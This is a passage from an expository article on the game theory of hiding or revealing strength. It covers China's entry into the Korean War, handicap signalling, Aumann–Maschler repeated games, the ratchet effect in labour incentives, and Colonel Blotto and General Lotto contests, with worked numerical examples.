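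- On 13 October, the Politburo decided to intervene anyway.

Zhou's warning was a large demand, and a claimant feigning weakness avoids large demands. The American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, thought the warning was probably a bluff. If Kim is right that Mao had just refused to send troops, Acheson's view had some merit, and Chinese concealment had not misled him. Shen thinks instead that Mao's message to Stalin was deliberately ambiguous and meant to gain time. Chen and another historian, William Stueck, think the warning itself was meant to gain time for preparations and to justify the intervention.

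Slantchev says that China softened its demands, at one point accepting that South Korean troops could cross the parallel if American troops did not. This would correspond to the lower demand in his model. Kim notes that the Indian government passed such a message to Britain, but no Chinese document contains it. The mildest version of the demand may therefore have come from an intermediary.

The reasons for the decision of 13 October also fit the model poorly. In a telegram sent the next morning, Mao wrote that if China placed forces in the mountains north of Pyongyang, American and South Korean troops would be concerned and stop advancing. China could then hold the north without fighting and use the time to train and equip its army. Later that day he wrote that if the enemy stayed around Pyongyang and Wonsan for the next six months, China would not attack those cities.

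This had some basis. MacArthur had ordered his non-Korean troops to stay south of a line across North Korea, and on 10 October Britain assured China that only Korean troops would go near the Chinese border. But MacArthur relaxed the limit on 17 October and removed it a week later. Chinese troops crossed the Yalu on 19 October, and Mao ordered a switch to an offensive plan on 21 October.

If Kim is right, the leaders who sent the army hoped its presence would stop the enemy, which could work only if the enemy knew it was there. The attempt to gain by surprise began after 21 October, when the chance to bargain had mostly passed. Slantchev allows that war may have been unavoidable by November. The soldiers also had a simpler reason to hide, since enemy pilots could easily bomb a column they could see, whatever enemy commanders thought of China's strength.

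American records give some support to Schelling's suggestion that China gave up a real chance of deterrence. In September, President Truman authorised the occupation of North Korea only if no major Soviet or Chinese force had entered the country or announced that it would. China might therefore have achieved more by moving early and openly, if American leaders had believed what they saw.

*(Mis)interpreting Threats* (2007) describes American officials in the Korean War who kept their original assumptions as the signs grew more ominous, some of them even after China had intervened. For Shai and Chen, in *An Eye for an Eye*, the central puzzle of the case is why the Truman administration took repeated Chinese threats for deception. If the Americans were this hard to convince, their surprise in November is weak evidence that Chinese restraint at the bargaining table caused it.

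Zhou may have had another reason to deliver his threat privately. Slantchev discusses a 2007 model by Shuhei Kurizaki in which private threats can work because an opponent loses less by backing down in private. In that model, a strong state gains nothing from seeming weak. Slantchev (2004) had already used China's entry into Korea to illustrate a different explanation of war, which suggests that many theories can fit this case.

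### Proving strength by giving some of it up

Reich (2022), in *Signaling Strength with Handicaps*, argues that a strong state can prove its strength, instead of feigning weakness, by openly reducing its ability to fight, or holding part of it back, without reducing its demand. This works if the strong state could still expect to win a war, while a weak state that did the same would have little hope. As in the biological models, the handicap must hurt a strong state less than a weak one.

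Handicaps are most useful to a state so strong that nobody would willingly fight it. Suppose that a strong claimant would win a war 92% of the time and a weak one 40%, that the two are equally common, and that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. An opponent who knew she faced a strong claimant would expect 0.08 − 0.1 = −0.02 from fighting, so she would rather give up everything. But if she always gave in to a demand for everything, weak claimants would demand it too. In one equilibrium, about 2 weak claimants make that demand for every 50 strong ones. The opponent refuses it 71% of the time to deter the other weak claimants, and a strong claimant gets 0.87 on average.

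Now suppose a handicap lowers a strong claimant's chance of winning to 90% and a weak one's to 10%. Fighting a handicapped strong claimant would net the opponent exactly zero, so she is willing to refuse him sometimes, even though she knows he is strong. If she refuses half the time, a weak claimant has no reason to copy him. A weak claimant who did would get everything half the time and fight a war worth nothing to him the other half, for an average of 0.5, which he can get safely by asking for it.

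The strong claimant still demands everything and now nets 0.90. By making himself slightly weaker, he has reduced the risk of war and increased his share. The handicap hurts him only if she refuses, because it makes no difference in peace.

The handicap would not help if it hurt both types equally. If the weak claimant also lost only 2 percentage points, his opponent would have to refuse 69% of the time to deter him. The strong claimant would then net 0.86, less than he would without a handicap.

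### Lincoln's delay

Reich's historical case is from the American Civil War. In the summer of 1862, after the Confederates had driven the Union army back from Richmond, Abraham Lincoln told his cabinet that he wanted to declare all slaves in Confederate territory free. The declaration might cause unrest behind enemy lines, but Britain and France were inclined to intervene on the Confederate side, and Secretary of State William Seward warned that they would see it as an act of desperation. Lincoln waited until after the Union victory at Antietam in September.

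Reich sees the delay as a handicap because Lincoln held back a useful weapon to show that the Union could win without it. This reasoning is similar to countersignalling.

Seward's fear was reasonable. When Lincoln issued the Emancipation Proclamation, British newspapers mocked it as his "last card", and two senior British ministers renewed their calls for action. Lincoln himself told a visiting judge that it was his "last trump card", according to Richardson (2022) in *January 1, 2022*.

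But this shows only that issuing the proclamation looked weak, not that withholding it had looked strong. Lincoln had discussed the plan with his cabinet but not in public, so foreign governments could take the delay as a sign of strength only if they knew or guessed that he was holding the measure back. The delay was also short, and it ended with the victory at Antietam. Reich accepts that the battle moved Britain away from intervention, so it may have been the more important signal.

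### Which choice suits which strength

Reich points out that his assumptions reverse Slantchev's. In the feint, the opponent's preparations hurt a strong claimant more than a weak one (by 20 percentage points against 5 in the first example), whereas in the handicap the loss has to fall mainly on the weak. A state choosing between them can therefore ask what its strength consists of and how much of that strength would remain if the enemy knew about it.

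A reserve behind a hill, or a plan of attack, loses much of its value once the enemy can prepare for it. A large and well-supplied army loses much less, so its commander can leave some regiments at home and still expect to win. If a state is weaker overall but has one hidden strength, that strength is usually like the reserve, losing much of its value once the enemy knows about it. The state can't do without it, and the opponent's most effective response may be aimed at it. If such a state can gain anything by hiding its strength, it will do so by feigning weakness.

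A state loses little by revealing a strength if war would begin before its opponent could respond, and it may win a better settlement. Reich cites work by Green and Long (2020) on states that show their strength by making secret military technology public. States should find such disclosure most attractive when rivals cannot quickly find a countermeasure.

Single cases like these cannot show how often states feign weakness or accept a handicap, and feints would be hard to count. In the first example, the opponent accepts every feint and never finds out, so a historian who looked only at surprise attacks would miss them all. Restraint can also have other causes. In a later theory, Reich predicts that states determined to fight won't bother with costly signals, and that others will take diplomatic effort as a sign of hesitation. A quiet government might therefore be weak, hiding its strength,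 or determined to fight.

Secret alliances may offer a better test. Treaties often come to light eventually whether or not a war follows, so historians could compare secret treaties with public ones. If Slantchev is right, states should keep an alliance secret mainly when a likely attacker would have the time and means to respond to it.

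## How fast to use a secret advantage in a repeated game

China's hidden army could surprise American forces only once, but some secret advantages work again and again until the enemy learns of them. An army that can read its enemy's messages could act on every one, but the enemy would soon notice that its plans kept failing and change its code. If the army never acted on the messages, breaking the code would have gained it nothing.

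In reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how much of a secret advantage to use. Their theory covers two players with directly opposed interests who play the same game many times, when only one of them knows which game it is. Renault's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (2018) sets out the main results and their proofs.

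### A raider who knows where the goods are

In this example, a raider attacks one of two depots every night and a defender guards one. Only one depot holds anything valuable, and it is the same one throughout. The raider knows which one it is, but the defender thinks it is equally likely to be the north depot (state A) or the south depot (state B). She sees which depot he attacks, but doesn't find out what she has lost until the game ends. The raider's gains are as follows.

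| | Defender guards south | Defender guards north |
|---|---|---|
| Raider attacks north | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0 |
| Raider attacks south | 0 | 0 in A, 1 in B |

If there is only one night, the raider should attack the full depot. The defender guards the wrong one half the time, so the raider gains ½ on average. But if he does this on the first of many nights, she will know where the goods are and guard them from then on, and he will gain nothing more. Over many nights, he does better by tossing a coin each night to choose which depot to attack. He then attacks the full depot half the time, finds it unguarded on half of those nights, and gains an average of ¼ a night for as long as the game lasts.

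Let *p* be the probability that the uninformed player gives to state A. If the informed player ignores what he knows, both players are in effect playing the average of the two matrices, *p*A + (1 − *p*)B. Let *u*(*p*) be the value of this average game, which is the most the informed player can then guarantee himself per round. In the raiding game, the average matrix has *p* in one corner, 1 − *p* in the opposite corner and zeros elsewhere, so *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*), which is ¼ when *p* = ½.

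Aumann and Maschler proved that in a long game the informed player can guarantee an average of cav *u*(*p*) and no more, where cav *u* is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *u*. Its graph has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph of *u*. The curve *p*(1 − *p*) is already concave, so the string lies on it everywhere, and the raider cannot average more than ¼ in the long run.

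### Revealing all of a secret, or part of it

If every payoff in the raiding game changes sign, the informed player should use his knowledge openly. For example, a convoy takes the north or the south road each day while an enemy watches one of them. One road has an exposed stretch, and only the convoy's commander knows which. He loses 1 if he takes the exposed road while the enemy is watching it. Choosing by coin toss would lose him ¼ a day, but taking the safe road every day loses him nothing. The enemy soon works out which road is exposed but can't use the knowledge. Here *u*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero at both ends and negative in between, so the string lies flat at zero.

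Another of Aumann and Maschler's games calls for something in between. The informed player chooses a row, his opponent chooses a column, and she pays him these amounts:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 in A, 0 in B | 0 in A, 4 in B | 2 in A, −2 in B |
| Bottom | 4 in A, 0 in B | 0 in A, 4 in B | −2 in A, 2 in B |

In effect, the opponent can bet on state B (Left), bet on state A (Middle) or hedge (Right). If she bets, she loses nothing when she is right and 4 when she is wrong. If she hedges, she loses 2 when he has chosen the row that fits the state and gains 2 when he has chosen the other row.

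If she thinks the states are equally likely and he ignores what he knows, she can hedge every round and lose nothing on average. If he plays Top in A and Bottom in B, he earns 2 in the first round whatever she does, but his move reveals the state, so she bets correctly in every later round and he earns nothing more.

He can do better by choosing a row at random at the start and keeping to it. He chooses Top with probability ¾ in state A and ¼ in state B. When the opponent sees Top, she raises her probability for A from ½ to (½ × ¾) / (½ × ¾ + ½ × ¼) = ¾. If she bets on A, she loses 4 a quarter of the time. If she hedges, she loses 2 three-quarters of the time and gains 2 otherwise. Both choices lose her 1 on average, while a bet on B loses her 3. Seeing Bottom lowers her probability for A to ¼, and the same calculation applies with the states reversed. He therefore earns an average of 1 a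 round indefinitely, because she knows too little to bet safely and his row matches the state too often for her to hedge without loss.

In this betting game, *u*(*p*) is the smallest of 4*p*, 4(1 − *p*) and |4*p* − 2|. It peaks at 1 when *p* is ¼ or ¾ and drops to 0 at ½, so the string runs straight from one peak to the other.

| Average payoff in the long run, from *p* = ½ | Ignoring the information | Using it fully | Best possible |
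|---|---|---|---|
| Raiding game | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Convoy game | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Betting game | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The informed player should conceal his information where the curve touches the string. Where the string runs above the curve, he should reveal just enough to move his opponent's belief to one end or the other of that stretch. He needs to look at the whole curve, not just the part near *p*. In the betting game, *u* is a straight line between ¼ and ½, so if the opponent's probability for A is 0.4, small revelations gain nothing on average. But a larger revelation that moves her belief to either ¼ or ¾ raises his payoff from 0.4 to 1. If her probability were 0.2, no revelation would help him.

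Being behind overall doesn't affect this choice. Subtracting 1 from every payoff in both states lowers the curve and the string by 1, so the best strategy stays the same. In the lottery contest, an underdog had a special reason to hide a strength, because a favourite who learned of it would try harder. In the repeated game, the choice depends only on what the opponent could do with the knowledge.

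### Why the theorem holds

The informed player can reach any point on the string by drawing lots, as he did in the betting game. Suppose he wants to move his opponent's belief from *p* to *p*₁ with probability λ and to *p*₂ otherwise, where λ*p*₁ + (1 − λ)*p*₂ = *p*. He sends the signal for *p*₁ with probability λ*p*₁/*p* in state A and λ(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*) in state B. If he then ignores what he knows about the state, he earns λ*u*(*p*₁) + (1 − λ)*u*(*p*₂) on average, which is the height at *p* of the straight line joining the points on the curve at *p*₁ and *p*₂.

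He can't do better, because he can't keep changing her belief by large amounts. An opponent who understands his strategy updates by Bayes' rule after each round. Her belief after the next round must equal her current belief on average, since otherwise she should have changed her mind already. So if she starts with belief *p*, the squares of all the changes in her belief add up to at most *p*(1 − *p*) on average. When *p* is ½, for example, her belief moves by 0.1 or more in at most 25 rounds on average, however long the game.

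When her belief hardly moves, he must be acting nearly the same way in both states, so he can earn little more than *u* at that belief. Her beliefs average *p*, so the average of *u* over them cannot be higher than the string at *p*.

By the same argument, with two states and *p* = ½, the informed player's average payoff over *T* rounds exceeds its long-run level by at most *M*/√*T*, where *M* is the largest payoff in the matrices. In the raiding game, he can therefore average at most 0.35 over 100 nights.

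A real defender may not know the raider's strategy, and so could not calculate these beliefs. Kohlberg showed in 1975, as Renault explains, that she can hold the raider to the same value without them. She keeps two running scores of what he would have gained so far, one if the goods were in the north and one if they were in the south. She guards each depot more often the further its score is above ¼, and in the long run neither score stays above that level.

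The informed player can also use revelation as a threat without carrying it out. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) gives a condition under which these games have an equilibrium with no signalling. The betting game has one in which the players repeat a four-round cycle. The opponent plays Left, Middle, Right and Right, while the informed player plays Top, Top, Top and Bottom. He earns 4 per cycle in either state, an average of 1 a round, and she learns nothing. If she tried to save money by hedging more often, he could start to signal and would still average 1.

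Half of the theorem carries over to games in which players care about something other than the long-run average. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) studied a broad class of payoffs that no finite number of early rounds can affect. The most the informed player can guarantee is still cav *u*, but his opponent may be unable to stop him from getting more.

### The end of the game, and impatience

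If the state stays fixed and the game is long, the informed player can reveal everything he intends to reveal in the first round. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) contrasts this with games in which the state changes from time to time. In those games, the opponent's information goes out of date and her belief drifts, so the informed player may want to reveal something again whenever her belief enters a range where concealment gives him a low payoff.

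In a short game, a player has less reason to protect a secret as the end approaches. Suppose the raiding game lasts two nights, and the raider attacks the full depot on the first night with probability *x*, which is at least ½. He gains *x*/2 that night. The defender then believes with probability *x* that the depot he attacked is the full one, and the second night is worth 1 − *x* to the raider. Raising *x* by 0.1 therefore gains him 0.05 on the first night and loses him 0.1 on the second. He should choose a depot by coin toss on the first night and attack the full one on the second, for an average of 0.375 per night.

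Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, calculated the best strategies for games of up to five rounds. With three nights, the raider also does best by saving the secret for the last night, and earns 0.333 a night. With four or five nights, the raider does very slightly better by leaking a little earlier. The average value of the secret never rises as the game gets longer.

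Discounting also favours early use. Suppose each night counts for a share λ of the total value of that night and all later ones. Attacking the full depot from the start then earns λ/2, and tossing a coin every night earns ¼, so open use beats coin-tossing only if λ is more than ½, meaning that tonight matters more than all later nights combined. A risk of elimination has the same effect as discounting. If the defender has a 60% chance of catching the raider for good after each night, the raider should attack the full depot at once. A side close to defeat may therefore need to use its secret early, because it may not last long enough to benefit from waiting.

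### A test with students

Jacquemet and Koessler had pairs of participants play such games at the University of Strasbourg in 2007. Each pair played one type of game 20 times, for one to five rounds each time. One type was the raiding game with payoffs ten times as large, and another was a rescaled betting game.

In the third type of game, the informed player should reveal everything, even though this helps his opponent. One row gives him 4 or 6, depending on her choice, and the other gives him 0. Only he knows which row is the good one. Once he has used it, she can limit him to 4, but he would average only 2.5 if he ignored his information.

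| Informed player's average payoff | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raiding game, predicted | 5.00 | 3.75 | 3.33 | 3.21 | 3.07 |
| Raiding game, observed | 4.62 | 3.14 | 3.53 | 3.09 | 2.65 |
| Raiding game, neither player informed | 2.19 | 2.50 | 2.85 | 2.47 | 2.10 |
| Betting game, predicted | 6.00 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Betting game, observed | 5.52 | 5.22 | 4.45 | 4.60 | 4.75 |
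| Full-revelation game, predicted | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.33 | 4.25 | 4.20 |
| Full-revelation game, observed | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.40 | 4.36 | 4.21 |

Participants used information well but hid it poorly. In the raiding game, uninformed players' choices followed the true state more closely than they would have if the informed players had concealed it properly. Nick Feltovich had earlier found that informed players also overused their information in a two-round version. These mistakes are understandable, because the exact strategy is hard to work out and, as Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) noted, nobody had yet studied algorithms for finding it.

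Informed players never did worse than players in pairs where neither knew the state. In the five-round raiding game, though, this comparison overstates the benefit of knowing the state, because the uninformed pairs happened to average only 2.10 when theory predicts 2.5. The informed players' 2.65 is not statistically significantly higher than 2.5. The full-revelation and betting games each had only one session, with 12 and 11 pairs respectively, so their close fit to the predictions deserves some caution.

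### The ratchet effect

Workers have a similar reason to hide what they can do when a boss uses this year's output to set next year's target. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described this way of setting targets as almost universal in economic planning. Workers hold back now to avoid harder targets later, which economists call the ratchet effect. An able worker in Spence's market wanted employers to recognise her ability because they paid her what she was worth, but a single boss who knows what she can do may demand more for the same pay.

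In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) modelled a planner and a factory over two years. The planner pays a fixed amount, which can be negative, plus a bonus for each unit of output. It cannot promise in the first year how it will pay in the second. The factory is either able or less able, and only the factory knows which.

As a worked example with their cost formula, suppose that making *y* units costs the factory *y*²/(2θ), where θ is 3 for an able factory and 1 for a less able one, and that the two types are equally common. Each unit is worth 2 to the planner, and raising 1 to pay the factory costs society 2. If there were only one year, the planner's best bonus would be 0.8 per unit. At that bonus, an able factory would choose to make 2.4 units and a less able one 0.8.

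- If an able factory makes only 0.8 units, it gives up 1.28 in bonuses and saves 0.85 in costs, so hiding its ability costs it 0.43 in the first year.
- If the planner finds out that the factory is able, it sets the second year's terms so that the factory makes no profit.
- If the planner still thinks both types equally likely, it has to pay enough to keep a less able factory running, and an able one makes a profit of 0.64 on those terms.
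- If the planner is sure that the factory is less able, it stops worrying about overpaying an able one and raises the bonus to 1. An able factory would then make a profit of 1.

Factories discount next year's profit by a factor δ. All able factories hide if 0.64δ is more than 0.43, which means δ is above about two-thirds. None hide if δ is below 0.43, because the largest possible profit next year is 1. Between these values, only some hide. The more factories hide, the more the planner suspects a factory with low output, and the less profitable hiding is.

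| Discount factor | Able factories that hide their ability |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.6 | 42% |
| 0.7 | All |

The planner can learn which factories are able by paying a larger bonus in the first year, which increases what an able factory loses by hiding. With a discount factor of 0.5, a bonus of 0.87 instead of 0.80 would be enough to make every able factory reveal itself. Freixas and colleagues show that the best first-year bonus is at least as high as the best bonus in a one-year relationship, provided that a higher bonus always increases the loss from hiding.

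### When abilities differ only slightly

*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a regulator that pays a firm according to its costs. When the firm's ability can take any value in a range, no first-year payment scheme has an equilibrium in which every type of firm reveals its ability.

This is because a small pretence costs almost nothing. In the factory example, the cost of hiding depends on the square of the gap in ability, while next year's profit depends on the gap itself. If θ were 1.2 for the able factory instead of 3, then at a bonus of 0.8 hiding would cost it only 0.011 and bring a profit of 0.064. The cost is a fortieth of what it was at θ = 3 and the profit is a tenth, so every type wants to pass for one just below it. The regulator could pay firms enough to stop them hiding, but the money would then attract slightly less able firms, which could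 take it in the first year and quit in the second.

In Grafen's model, males could separate across a continuous range of qualities because a female who recognised a good male gave him more. The regulator, by contrast, uses what it learns about the firm to take away its profit.

The ratchet effect depends on the regulator's freedom to change the terms. Laffont and Tirole show that a regulator that could commit to its terms would do best to offer the ideal one-year scheme twice, ignoring in the second year what it learned in the first. Firms would then have no reason to hide their advantages. But such a promise is hard to keep, and one administration usually can't bind the next.

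### Tree planters and salespeople

Tree planters often earn a piece rate that depends on how difficult the land is, so they can gain by making a site look harder than it is. Bellemare and Shearer (2014), in *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, ran an experiment at one planting company. Workers started on a site at a trial rate, and the firm told them it would raise the rate if, after a few days, average productivity was lower than on a similar site where the rate was fixed. The researchers estimated that productivity was 20% to 40% lower without the fixed rate. The drop was smaller when workers had less time left to benefit from a higher rate, as the theory predicts.

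This is strong evidence that workers hold back when it pays. But the firm announced its rule in advance, so the experiment does not show how much workers hold back when they only suspect that good results will count against them. Bellemare and Shearer also see support for moving workers between sites as a remedy, since a worker who will soon leave a site gains little by keeping its rate high.

Two studies of beverage salespeople in Chile looked at ordinary sales targets. *Incentives and Ratcheting in a Multiproduct Firm* reports a field experiment that varied the monthly goals of 53 salespeople. Without ratcheting, they sold more of a type of product when effort on it paid better. Those who expected this month's sales to raise their future goals a lot sold less of it when effort on it paid better.

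In *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, Bojilov, Poblete and Brahm (2026) used the reorganisation of a salesforce to estimate how much ratcheting reduces sales. Reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19% on average. Most of the loss came from moving from little or no ratcheting to some, so a firm that only softens its rule may gain less than it hopes. They describe earlier field estimates as mixed and suggest that differences in the amount of ratcheting may explain why.

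None of these field studies shows that workers were hiding a talent their employer didn't know about. If a firm automatically raises next month's target after a good month, even a salesperson whose ability is common knowledge has a reason to hold back. The studies therefore support the general incentive to hold back better than they support the models of Freixas and of Laffont and their colleagues, in which the boss learns a secret and acts on it.

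### Competition for able workers

A boss can take away an able worker's gains only if the worker has no better job to go to. Suppose a worker faces the same numbers as the factory, but showing her ability would bring her an offer from another employer worth 0.6 next year. Hiding her ability could then gain her at most 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 next year, less than the 0.43 she gives up now by hiding it, so she should show it even if she doesn't discount the future at all.

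*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory labour market without competition, and competition nearly eliminated them. Laffont and Tirole mention a model by Bengt Holmström in which a worker in a competitive market tries to prove that he is efficient, whereas the firm in their own model may try to prove that it is inefficient.

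## Contests between sides with unequal budgets

A newcomer in a lottery contest can always try harder if the prize is worth the effort. But an army in the field, or a political campaign in its last week, has fixed resources and gains nothing by saving any. Frightening or provoking such a rival can change where it uses its resources, but not how much it uses.

### Colonel Blotto and General Lotto

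In a Colonel Blotto game, two sides simultaneously divide fixed budgets among several battlefields. The side that sends more to a field wins it, and each side tries to maximize the total value of the fields it wins. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the game to the mathematician Émile Borel, who formulated it in 1921. The economist Brian Roberson worked out the case of unequal budgets and three or more equally valuable fields only in 2006. Researchers have applied the game to elections, advertising and computer security.

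The General Lotto game is easier to solve because each side only has to stay within its budget on average. A side with a budget of 2 can sometimes send 4 if it sends less at other times.

Suppose that the weaker side has a budget of *A*, the stronger side has *B*, and they fight over a single prize worth 1.

1. The stronger side can send a random amount, with every value from 0 to 2*B* equally likely. It then sends *B* on average, and a weaker side that sends *x* wins with probability *x*/(2*B*). Since *x* averages *A*, the weaker side can't win more than *A*/(2*B*) on average.
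2. The weaker side can stay away with probability 1 − *A*/*B* and otherwise draw from the same range, from 0 to 2*B*. It then sends *A* on average. A stronger side that sends *y* loses with probability (*A*/*B*)(1 − *y*/(2*B*)), which averages *A*/(2*B*) when *y* averages *B*. The weaker side therefore wins at least this much.

The weaker side's share is therefore *A*/(2*B*). With budgets of 1 and 2, it stays out of half the contests and wins half of those it enters, so it gets a quarter of the value. With several fields, each side scales its draws to the value of each field, and the shares don't change.

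The two games often give the same answer. According to *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (2026), both sides can follow their Lotto strategies without ever exceeding their budgets if no field is worth more than *A*/(2*B*) of the total. With budgets of 1 and 2, four equally valuable fields are enough.

The rule for winning can matter more than the budgets. If a defender loses everything when an attacker breaks through at any one of five points, Paarporn and Marden's formula multiplies the attacker's budget by five. A defender with a budget of 2 then beats an attacker with a budget of 1 only 20% of the time. The attacker puts its whole budget into one point chosen at random, so the defender has to cover all five.

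### Why the allocation has to be unpredictable

The weaker side wins its quarter only because the stronger side can't tell where the weaker side will put its resources. If the stronger side could see the allocation before moving, it could match the weaker side on every field and win them all.

The stronger side also does worse if it is predictable. Suppose it has a budget of 2 and always sends 0.2 to each of ten fields. A rival with a budget of 1 can send slightly more than 0.2 to four fields and win 40% of the value instead of 25%.

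An army may want to hide its allocation, its total budget, or its intention to fight for a particular field, and the value of secrecy is different for each. The total budget is the army's type because it is fixed once the contest begins, whereas the army chooses its allocation and which fields to fight for.

Even a small leak about a side's allocation can considerably reduce its chance of winning. In *The Value of Compromising Strategic Intent in General Lotto Games*, Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2024) gave one side a sensor that reports only whether the other has sent more than a certain amount. In their example, a side with a budget of 10 faces one with a budget of 7. Without the sensor, the weaker side wins 35% of the time. If the stronger side learns whether the weaker one has sent more than 13, the weaker side wins only 26.5% of the time.

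A sensor also helps a weaker side. By the same formulas, the side with a budget of 7 would win about 47% of the time if it could learn whether its rival had sent more than 10, almost making up for its smaller budget. The sensor's value depends on its threshold, and a sensor set at zero, or far above what either side is likely to send, reveals nothing useful.

Resources placed openly still help, because the rival has to outbid them. Under Paarporn and Marden's formulas, a side with a budget of 1 facing a rival with 2 gets a quarter of the value if it hides its whole allocation, a sixth if it places half its budget openly in advance, and nothing if it places all of it openly. The stronger side loses less from openness. If the side with 2 places half its budget openly, its share falls only from 75% to 73%.

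### Hiding the size of a fixed budget

With fixed budgets, an underdog gains nothing by hiding a strength that would still leave him behind, though he did gain in the lottery contest. This is because the stronger side's best strategy in the derivation above is to draw from 0 to 2*B*, which doesn't depend on *A*. If the rival has a budget of 2, the underdog wins 12.5% with a budget of 0.5 and 37.5% with a budget of 1.5, whether or not the rival knows which he has.

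A side can benefit from hiding its budget when that budget is larger than its rival's. Suppose the rival has a budget of 1, and the first side is equally likely to have 0.5 or 1.5.

| Actual budget | Share if the rival knows the budget | Share if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 75% |

A rival that knew it faced a budget of 1.5 would stay out a third of the time and otherwise send a random amount between 0 and 3. If it doesn't know the budget, its best strategy is to send a random amount between 0 and 2. The side with 1.5 can then send between 1 and 2 each time and win three-quarters of the contests.

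In the lottery contest, a newcomer who was far enough ahead benefited from showing it, but a rival with a fixed budget has no reason to try less.

Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021), in *A General Lotto game with asymmetric budget uncertainty*, solved this game for any two possible budgets. On average, the side with the private budget does at least as well as it would if its rival learned the budget, because one side's gain is the other's loss and the rival can always ignore what it learns. Paarporn and colleagues write that this side does better, but the underdog above breaks even.

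Keeping a budget secret is different from making it random, which can reduce a side's winnings even if its average budget stays the same. Against a rival with a budget of 1, a side that always has 1 wins half the value. If it secretly had either 0 or 2, with equal probability, it would win only 37.5% on average.

### A rival who buys its budget

Many rivals can decide how much to spend after learning what they face. A company may hire more staff when it sees a competitor's plans, and a government may raise its defence budget. Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth 1. The first has a budget of *A*, and its rival then buys a budget of *b* at a price of *k* per unit.

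If the rival buys at least *A*, it nets 1 − *A*/(2*b*) − *kb*. Another unit raises its share at the rate *A*/(2*b*²), so it keeps buying until this equals *k*, which gives

*b* = √(*A*/(2*k*)).

If the first side has a budget of *A* and each unit costs the rival *k*, the rival's best budget is *b* = √(*A*/(2*k*)). This is at least *A* only while *A* is no more than 1/(2*k*). Above that threshold, each unit would cost the rival more than it won, so the rival buys nothing. Below it, the first side's share is *A*/(2*b*), or √(*kA*/2). If *k* = 0.5, the threshold is 1.

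| First side's budget | Rival buys | First side's share | Rival's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| 1.44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rival buys more as the other side's budget grows, until that budget is so large that the rival gives up. Effort also rose and then fell with a rival's ability in the lottery contest, but here it drops suddenly. Raising a side's budget from just under 1 to 1 increases its winnings from about half the prize to all of it.

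If both possible budgets are below the threshold, a side with the larger budget wants to hide it. If budgets of 0.25 and 0.64 are equally likely and the rival can't tell which it faces, the rival buys 0.667, based on the average budget of 0.445. A side with 0.64 then wins 0.48, up from 0.40 when the rival knows its budget, while a side with 0.25 wins only 0.19, down from 0.25.

Both types want to seem weak, as in the lottery contest with a strong incumbent. If the weak can prove their budgets, they will, and staying silent then reveals strength. Averaged over both budgets, secrecy raises the share only from 0.325 to 0.334, so a side that had to choose a policy before knowing its budget would gain little from secrecy.

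### When disclosure deters

Disclosure becomes attractive when the larger possible budget is above the threshold. Suppose the first side has a budget of 1.44 a quarter of the time and 0.64 otherwise. A rival who doesn't know which budget it faces buys 0.917 in resources, more than it would buy against either budget if it knew. The first side therefore does worse by staying silent whichever budget it has. Its share is 0.79 instead of 1 with the larger budget, and 0.35 instead of 0.40 with the smaller one. Full disclosure raises its average share from 0.458 to 0.55. The rival also gains, because it no longer buys resources to fight an opponent it can't profitably challenge.

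*Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games* (Paarporn and Brown, 2022) shows that the first side can do even better with a signal that is sometimes false. Out of 36 occasions, it has the larger budget on 9 and the smaller one on 27. It reports "large" on all 9 and on 11 of the 27. The average budget behind a report of "large" is then exactly 1, which is just enough for the rival to buy nothing. The first side wins everything on those 20 occasions and 0.40 on the other 16, for an average of 0.733. This is the string construction from repeated games with a secret.

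The first side must commit to its reporting policy before it knows its budget. Otherwise it would always report "large" when its budget was small, and the rival would ignore the report. Lying carries no penalty in the model, unlike in Spence's market, so in practice an outside body would have to issue the reports, or the first side would have to be bound by a rule it couldn't break.

Unless the larger budget is rare and more than twice the smaller one, Paarporn and Brown found that disclosure helps exactly when the larger budget is enough to deter the rival but the average is not. No signal helps if even the larger budget is too small, and if the average is already enough, the first side wins everything by staying silent. The gain is greatest when the average is just below the threshold, where a signal can nearly double the first side's share. Paarporn and Brown assumed that a side with the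 larger budget always reports it truthfully, though their calculations suggest that the result doesn't depend on this.

A side that buys its resources can also use secrecy to deter opponents. Paarporn and colleagues studied a commander who equips forces on two fronts, each against a different opponent. The commander can announce that a lottery will set the size of each force but keep the result secret. This gains the commander nothing if everyone has a fixed budget, but it can multiply the commander's net payoff by up to four if everyone pays by the unit.

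For example, let each front be worth 1, and let resources cost the commander 1 per unit and the opponents 0.5. If the opponents can see the forces, the commander does best to send 0.0625 to each front. Each opponent then buys 0.25, so the commander wins an eighth of each prize on average and nets 0.0625 per front. Suppose the commander instead hides the forces and gives each front an even chance of getting 0.5 or nothing. An opponent wins an empty front without buying anything, and any resources it bought would raise its expected winnings only by what they cost, so it buys none. The commander wins each front half the time, spends an average of 0.25 on it, and nets 0.25.

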